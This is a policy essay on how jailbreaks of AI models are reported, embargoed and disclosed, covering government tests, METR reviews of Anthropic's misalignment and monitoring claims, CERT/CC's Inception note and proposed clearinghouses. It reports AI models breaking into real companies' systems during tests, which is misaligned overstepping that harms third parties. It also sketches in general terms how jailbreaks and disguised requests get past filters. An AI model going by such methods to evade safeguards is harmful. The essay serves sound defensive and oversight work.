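In 2024 the UK institute said it would keep its methods confidential and publish selected results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive information. These results can be informative. The institute announced that in its April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, its testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in conversations where the model acted as an agent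 over several steps.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The public therefore learned that a jailbreak existed, how broad it was and how long it had taken to find. They also learned that OpenAI had responded and that no independent tester had confirmed the fix. This told attackers that a search might succeed, but it didn't give them the prompt or the technique. A customer could reasonably ask OpenAI whether anyone had retested the safeguards since.

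The institute still couldn't make OpenAI submit a corrected version. It also tested requests that OpenAI had chosen, so the result shows that the jailbreak worked across the company's list, not across every kind of hacking. An institute that embarrasses a developer may worry about losing access to the next model. No public evidence shows that this worry has softened a report, but readers couldn't easily tell if it had.

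CAISI seems to find it easier to publish when it has no agreement with the developer. In September 2025 it published a comparison in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission. By contrast, the public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from one sentence written by Anthropic.

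CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose directive took Fable 5 offline. A developer might hesitate to show its worst jailbreaks to an agency whose parent department can restrict its product. Or it might cooperate more, for fear of seeming to hide something.

Most other findings by government testers reach the public through system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which they can do in a system card. But this duty applies when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, so the developer doesn't have to add a jailbreak that someone finds a month later.

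Another team's results can also differ considerably from a company's. CNAS reports that by January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defenses in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. In June, the UK institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, using expertise that included a stronger attack method it had developed in February. The two results are compatible because the tests, models and attackers differed.

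### What METR saw that the public did not

Independent reviewers can check whether a developer's public account is fair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this for Anthropic by agreement. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR used an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, along with other materials Anthropic supplied. The review discusses the redactions for the public version and says that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly.

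METR also ran a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted passages, but they have METR's independent opinion on whether those passages matter.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring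 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review covered misalignment, not jailbreaks, but it is directly relevant to confidential oversight. Someone who read only the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. A regulator that received only a redacted copy, as Illinois will with developers' audit reports, could make the same mistake. METR corrected the public impression without revealing the examples because it could publish its conclusions, which a bounty participant whose NDA covers all "findings" can't do. However, METR can't impose penalties, and it can review only what a developer agrees to show it.

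A developer cannot tell reviewers or regulators about weaknesses it doesn't know it has. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Because of the gap, the company retroactively reassessed the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low". A law requiring Anthropic to report every weakness it knew about would not have revealed the gap during those months, but outside testers might have found it.

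Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) discusses other embarrassing disclosures in the same document, including a case in which AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. But the company also chose the report's subjects. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists the report's three main threats as misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Hacking, the danger at issue when the government suspended Fable 5 two months earlier, is not among them.

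### One testing problem at four developers

An incident at Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking skills, shows what can happen when each developer decides separately when to disclose a problem. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment. The models had live internet access, although their instructions described a simulation. This was not a jailbreak, because nobody had tricked the models into ignoring their safeguards.

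*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. The four companies then disclosed the break-ins at different times over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems. Irregular did not say publicly until then that all four cases were part of the same issue, although journalists had already connected three of them in August.

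The separate announcements made the problem harder to understand. Four models breaking out of four companies' controls would be alarming evidence about the models, while one badly configured environment suggests that the developers should have supervised their supplier better. An authority that received all four reports in July could have spotted the connection immediately and warned the supplier's other customers. It could do the same for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, such as Inception.

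SB 53 probably didn't require any of these reports, because the break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, they might have counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. But incident reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers filed any or argued that the breaches weren't serious enough to report.

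### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

If a developer doesn't tell a regulator about a dangerous jailbreak, an employee may be able to. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't use an NDA or other contract to stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also can't punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

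An engineer who thought the March jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people could therefore warn the attorney general, even though the developer had no duty to report it. This is probably the best way under California law to tell an official about a jailbreak that hasn't caused harm. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. An engineer who feared something short of a catastrophe would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected legal violations. Illinois has similar provisions, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

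The tester who found the jailbreak has much less protection. SB 53 doesn't specify who must employ a covered employee, so staff at an outside testing company might argue that they qualify. But the act requires developers to post notices of these rights in their workplaces, which suggests that legislators had the developers' own staff in mind. Freelance bounty participants aren't employees at all. All three state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a harmless jailbreak isn't one. None of the laws cancels an outsider's NDA.

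Some older federal rules protect outsiders as well as employees. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields any individual from liability under trade secret law for telling the government in confidence about a suspected violation of the law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle charges that its agreements with customers had broken this rule. The rule could also protect a tester who reported that a developer had told investors its safeguards had held when it knew they had failed. But neither a jailbreak nor a delay in fixing it violates securities law by itself.

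European protection is broader. Under the code of practice, one sign of a healthy company is that it doesn't retaliate against "any person" who tells authorities about serious risks they learned of through work for the company. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to violations of the AI Act, also covers contractors and self-employed people, and they can't sign away its protection. A paid bounty participant might qualify but would need reason to believe that the developer had broken the law. A court elsewhere might also refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had warned officials of a grave danger, but the researcher would have to give the warning before knowing whether the court would protect them.

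The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would remove most of this uncertainty by expressly permitting reports to officials. It would also permit warnings to other developers, which whistleblower laws do little to protect because a competitor is not a public authority.

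## Disclosure after a deadline, and why it is harder for AI models

An exception to an NDA can let a researcher warn officials or a second developer, but it doesn't set a date after which the researcher may tell everyone else. People in software security have used such dates since about 2000. Applying them to jailbreaks is reasonable in principle but awkward, mainly because it is hard to tell when a model has been fixed.

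### From secrecy to deadlines

CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, opened in 1988 after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted thousands of computers. The center collected reports of flaws and passed them to the companies responsible. In its early years it generally published an advisory only when a fix was available, so if a company never fixed a flaw, its customers might never hear about it. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, and from 1993 many of them posted flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code.

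A compromise emerged in 2000. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote a policy that gave companies five working days to answer a report. That October, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. In 2010, Microsoft began calling this kind of arrangement "coordinated" disclosure instead of "responsible" disclosure, which had implied that anyone who published without permission was irresponsible.

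The process starts with a private report detailed enough for the company to reproduce the flaw. Under its *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm NCC Group also gives the company a draft of the advisory it plans to publish and offers help in understanding it. The embargo then gives the company time to write and test a patch. If all goes well, the patch and the advisory come out together. If the company misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway.

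CERT/CC still waits 45 days before publishing a flaw. It can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a widely used technical standard. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days. If a company releases a patch within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. A company that has nearly finished a patch can get 14 extra days. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days instead of 90.

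Project Zero added an earlier step in a trial that began in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report, and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It withholds all technical details until later. This is a useful precedent for jailbreaks because it lets the public see the company's conduct while the details of the flaw stay private.

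### Why the date gives the finder leverage

In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due. Microsoft had asked it to wait and complained that publication put customers at risk. The complaint was fair, and Google introduced the 14-day extension the following month. But other companies could see that Project Zero would enforce its deadline. In 2022 Project Zero reported that companies had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. The deadline may partly explain the drop, though companies also got better at releasing patches over those years.

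If a company does nothing about a finding, a deadline means it is published anyway, while the open-ended NDAs in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology programs keep it secret. With a deadline, an engineer who wants time to repair a safeguard can tell a manager that the flaw will be public on May 1. The engineer has no such argument if publication needs the company's consent, because the company can prevent it by not replying.

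Developers benefit from an agreed date too, because it commits the finder to stay quiet until then. Without one, finders set their own deadlines. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude models show jailbreak vulnerabilities, exfiltrate data*, an AI-written summary, describes a researcher who reportedly contacted Anthropic several times over 27 days, got no acknowledgment and then published a jailbreak of its Claude 4.6 models without redactions. If the account is right, the researcher waited less time than either CERT/CC or Project Zero would have, and gave attackers more detail than necessary. A prompt reply from Anthropic proposing a date might have prevented that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a similar warning from ordinary software. They treat an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft flaws as an example of what happens when companies overreach with legal threats or break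 commitments to finders.

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), a November 2026 news story, covers software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. According to the story, companies had fixed the five flaws that the firm Alt Security had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately had not been fixed. Careful finders usually publish after a fix, so the fixes may have led to the publicity. The 2010 study of patch releases is better evidence that disclosure makes companies fix flaws faster.

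### The Inception jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already taken one jailbreak, Inception, through this process. Its note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), credits Dave Kuszmar with reporting Inception, which worked on services from eight companies. The note also covers a second jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle, which worked on services from all of those companies except Meta. Almost the same wording worked on all the affected services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems.

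The center notified most of the developers on March 6, 2025, and published on April 25.

| Developer | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Called it a traditional jailbreak |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No date given | Unknown | No entry |

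Only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. The company thanked CERT/CC and said the internal settings its model had seemed to reveal were hallucinations. It disputed the type of flaw, calling it an ordinary jailbreak rather than a problem with the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by Inception, although it also lists DeepSeek among the services on which Inception worked.

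CERT/CC published without waiting for the developers that had said nothing, as a deadline is meant to allow. The public learned the names of the services, the dates of most of the notifications and the general idea behind each technique. CERT/CC left out the working prompts and the harmful answers, which nobody outside the companies needed. It called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought the number of affected services increased the danger.

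The note also omits the model versions, how often the jailbreaks worked and when each developer changed its safeguards, all of which would have been safe and useful to publish. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and altered their services, but the entries for individual companies contain only one statement and no repair dates. A customer comparing Claude with Gemini in May 2025 could not have learned from the note which was still vulnerable. X had only 17 days' notice, so its silence is weaker evidence of neglect than the silence of a company that had seven weeks.

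### A repair that may not have lasted

Kuszmar described this research in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, on July 14, 2026. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarizes the article, in which Kuszmar called for slower deployment of AI and more openness about its safety. According to iGuRu.gr, the research produced seven jailbreaks, which got models to give instructions for making firebombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both "resolved".

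Kuszmar tested Inception on Claude again a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and it reportedly worked with exactly the same prompts. Anthropic's executives celebrated the debut at Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so the test was probably in the middle of that month, nearly 19 months after CERT/CC published its note. Kuszmar argued that even the simplest blocklist should have caught the prompts. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly.

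The claim rests on Kuszmar's word, and its seriousness depends on which Claude model was tested and what it revealed. Directions for making a firebomb are easy to find elsewhere, and Anthropic concentrates its strongest safeguards on a few more serious dangers. The company may also have used "resolved" to mean only that it had blocked the most harmful answers, while still allowing the imagined scenarios that novelists and game designers legitimately use. Kuszmar also connects the unanswered reports with the Claude agents that got into outside companies' systems. That connection looks weak if Kuszmar meant the break-ins during Irregular's tests, because nobody had jailbroken the models there.

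Anthropic could settle most of this by giving the date of its fix, the test it used to confirm the fix and the result of running the same prompts today. CERT/CC could help by recording retests. Its note still listed Anthropic's status as "Unknown" when CERT/CC last revised it, four days after publication.

### What counts as fixed

A software patch can stop an attack by removing the faulty code it relies on, but adding a classifier or retraining a model usually just makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed. Suppose a new classifier blocks 99% of the versions of a jailbreak that attackers might write, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the classifier blocks 99.9%, the chance is about 10%.

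Public accounts of Anthropic's repair after the Amazon finding gave both of those figures, "over 99%" and 99.9%. The difference matters to a persistent attacker, even though the figures look almost the same in a press report. Real attempts aren't independent, because versions of one prompt often fail for the same reason. A developer may also close the account long before the hundredth try. The calculation is still a good reason to ask what a developer tested before accepting that a jailbreak is fixed.

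Variants survive partly because developers train models on attacks they have already seen. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher quoted in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, compares this to handing the model a list of forbidden acts, and no such list is complete. Quanta Magazine describes a related weakness in filters. Researchers including Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley disguised requests so that the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't understand them, but the more capable models behind the filters could, and answered. A developer could use a filter as capable as the model, but it would have to pay to run it on every request.

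Developers also replace their models every few months. A new model may react differently to an old prompt, so a jailbreak that had stopped working can work again without anyone having undone the fix. Programmers call this a regression and guard against it by rerunning old attacks on each new version. Developers could do the same with reported jailbreaks. This check would be inexpensive, and it would have caught what Kuszmar says happened if the developer had run it on every model it sold.

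Developers can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and the owners of those copies can train them further to weaken the refusals. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, points out that people who handle flaw reports must now account for altered copies that no developer controls. A disclosure deadline can't get those copies fixed. Keeping a jailbreak secret does little to protect them either, because someone who can retrain a model has little need for a jailbreak prompt. Secrecy matters more when the same prompt works on models that developers run on their own servers.

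A single jailbreak often works on models from several developers. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that researchers in Italy used poetry to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. *Policy Pulse* therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one company's bug. If a finder waits for every developer to fix its models, the slowest one can block publication. But publishing after the first few fixes leaves the other developers' models open to attack.

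Developers can update hosted models quickly, as Anthropic did after the Amazon finding, so CERT/CC's 45 days should be enough for a first repair in many cases. It is harder to decide how much longer to delay disclosure while outsiders look for variants.

To define "fixed" in a workable way, the finder and the developer would need to agree on a test in advance. They could choose a set of prompts, including reworded ones that the developer hadn't seen while building the repair, and a jailbreak success rate below which the finder would accept the repair. An outside tester could then run the prompts on every affected model. The threshold should be stricter for biology, where one successful jailbreak can be enough to cause serious harm, than for phishing emails.

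### Reports that nobody answers

All of this assumes that the developer replies. Barton-Cooper reported a chemical weapon jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025. SpaceXAI had sent only an automated response by the following August, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their essay. The embargo would have ended by mid-December under CERT/CC's rule, or in January under a 90-day deadline.

The essay was a limited form of disclosure. It named the company, the month of the report, the kind of danger and the lack of a reply, but not the method. SpaceXAI now has to explain its silence, or at least accept some embarrassment, and attackers have learned little. Readers still can't tell whether the company quietly fixed the jailbreak, because a developer that never answers can keep both its repairs and its failures secret.

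Finders sometimes withhold a method even when no contract requires it. In July 2026 Pliny, who had announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 on X the month before, withheld a technique. This restraint is welcome from someone who usually works in public, but it depends on one person's judgment. A private decision like this doesn't give the developer a deadline or ensure that anyone checks the repair.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they know on the relevant teams at AI developers to get their findings noticed. Most researchers don't have such contacts, so developers that want their findings need to read reports from people they don't know.

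### British advice on disclosure programs

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute addressed this in a joint post in September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security reported that they drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The NCSC's software guidance, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, starts with a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach someone who can act on them. SpaceXAI had an address, but it didn't help Barton-Cooper.

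According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies broadly welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. They advised developers to define what counts as success, and to look for and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting the public. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique ID numbers and tools for copying and sharing them.

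Giving each report a unique number would help with accountability. A tester could refer to a report without describing it, and a regulator could ask what happened to it. It would also be harder for a company to claim later that it had never received the report.

The agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that having a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left the most disputed matters open, including how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, how to judge severity, and how public the programs should be. They also did not say when a finder should be free to publish, so developers could follow all of the advice and still bar finders from ever publishing.

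### One report for many developers

Finders often don't know where to send a report about several models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and groups that keep databases of AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields, and the longest, run by the research organization MITRE, had 53.

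The figure of nine is less encouraging for jailbreaks than it appears. It includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's channels for vulnerabilities, but the biology bounties have their own, much stricter terms. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when a flaw could plausibly affect both. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, though people who handle reports said they needed this information to decide what was urgent.

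The same team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and built FLARE-AI, a free tool that produces one report for many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the reporter fills in six to 30 fields, depending on the case. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests who should get it. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

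A finder could report a jailbreak to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report can go into VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating software flaws. Specialists review it and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities and publish a note, as they did for Inception. A finder with no contacts at any developer could therefore get an established institution to set a disclosure date.

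When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organizations. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said they were working to connect the rest. They estimated that notifying a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more of filling out forms. The tool should save much of that time, but its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

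FLARE-AI doesn't release anyone from an NDA, and it can't make a developer open the message. Wide distribution is also risky for the worst jailbreaks. Recipients can include incident databases, whose main purpose is to inform the public, and every extra copy of a biology jailbreak could leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might target collections of unrepaired flaws, so a tool that doesn't store reports has an advantage. A finder with a dangerous method would do better to send the full version to the affected developers and one coordinator, and a summary to anyone else who needs to know.

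### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks and publish figures on each model's record. It would also check the identity of people who submit findings, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty from money that the developers contributed.

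The main attraction is that the developer would no longer decide when the embargo ended. The clearinghouse would also warn other companies when the finder can't. Developers might welcome this, since each would hear about jailbreaks that researchers had found in rivals' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the forum to publish how much its members use it. But members choose what to share, and outsiders can't check whether they left something out.

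CERT/CC is the obvious example to follow, but it may not be the right organization to coordinate jailbreak disclosure. Its staff know software, but judging a recipe for a toxin takes a chemist. A US government agency also sponsors it, which might make some foreign developers distrust it, although the only recorded reply in the Inception case came from a Chinese developer. Carnegie Mellon University mentions federal calls for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Such a clearinghouse could handle a jailbreak like Amazon's but might have no role in biology, where the NDAs are strictest.

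Funding is another difficulty, because a clearinghouse that depends on developers for its bounties might hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them. Contributions fixed for several years, regardless of the results, would reduce that pressure. To avoid holding a large collection of working attacks, the clearinghouse could delete prompts after the last retest or leave them with the developers, but a record that nobody can reproduce is less useful to a court.

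Participation would be voluntary unless a law required it. A developer could ignore an email from a clearinghouse just as it can ignore one from a researcher, but the published figures would then list it without a repair time, and buyers comparing models might notice.

### Releasing the facts in stages

A single publication date suits software because the patch makes most of the details safe to publish. For jailbreaks, it makes more sense to release different facts at different times. The developers and a suitable authority would get the full report at the start, and everyone else would learn about it gradually. The suggested periods in this schedule are based on those that CERT/CC and Project Zero use.

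| What comes out | When | The public gets | Courts get | Regulators get | Attackers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and dates | After the fix, or at 45 days | A reason to question the developer | A date to put in a complaint | A public record to compare with the developer's account | News that someone succeeded |
| Severity and repair time | After a retest, or at 90 days | A way to compare developers | Evidence about whether the delay was reasonable | Grounds to challenge a safety claim | A hint about which model to try |
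| General technique | When the fix holds on every hosted model it affects | Research on similar weaknesses | Help in linking a later attack to the report | A check that the fix covers variants | Real help if the fix fails |
| Dangerous outputs | Never | Nothing | Sealed access through an expert | Private access when necessary | Nothing |

The first notice could record only that a researcher reported a universal jailbreak in a named model on March 1, that the developer acknowledged the report on March 3, and that it released a fix on April 9. If the developer never replied, the notice would record that instead. Citing those dates in a lawsuit would make it easier for someone injured by a similar attack in July to get past a motion to dismiss and obtain the developer's files.

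Project Zero publishes its notices within a week, long before most flaws are fixed. Waiting up to 45 days is more cautious, and a severe biology jailbreak justifies the caution because even a bare notice may encourage some people to start looking for it. Customers would use the model during the wait without knowing about the report, but they could do little with the information in that time.

Where possible, someone other than the developer should rate the flaw's severity, scoring danger and ease of discovery separately so that keeping the flaw secret doesn't make it look less severe. The repair time should run until a fix passes its retest. If a developer announces a fix after 39 days, an outsider gets past it, and a second fix passes on day 70, the published repair time should be 70 days. This would discourage developers from marking a report "resolved" too early.

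CERT/CC's note on Inception outlined the techniques before the center could report which developers had made which repairs. That was tolerable for low-severity jailbreaks, and the description may have helped developers the center hadn't contacted. For a biology jailbreak, it would be safer to publish the repair times first and describe the technique only after an outside tester had checked the affected models. Downloadable models need an exception because some copies will never be fixed. The finder would instead have to consider whether the technique still threatened any hosted model, and how much it added to what people could already do by retraining their own copies.

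Keeping the outputs secret forever does very little harm, because a jury doesn't need to read a toxin recipe if an expert can testify about whether it works. Whether to keep the working prompt secret is less clear. Publishing it might eventually be harmless if the model is weak and old, but a finder who has published the general technique has already given other researchers most of what they need.

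The schedule does weaken the finder's threat. Project Zero can make a company hurry because companies believe it will publish full details. A responsible researcher can't credibly threaten to publish a working method for making a pathogen. A developer that ignored the report would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, but its model would be no easier to attack than before. Bad publicity may be enough to move a company that sells to banks and governments. If a company doesn't care about publicity, the authority that received the full report on the first day would have to apply the pressure, and it would need the power to order a repair or restrict the model.
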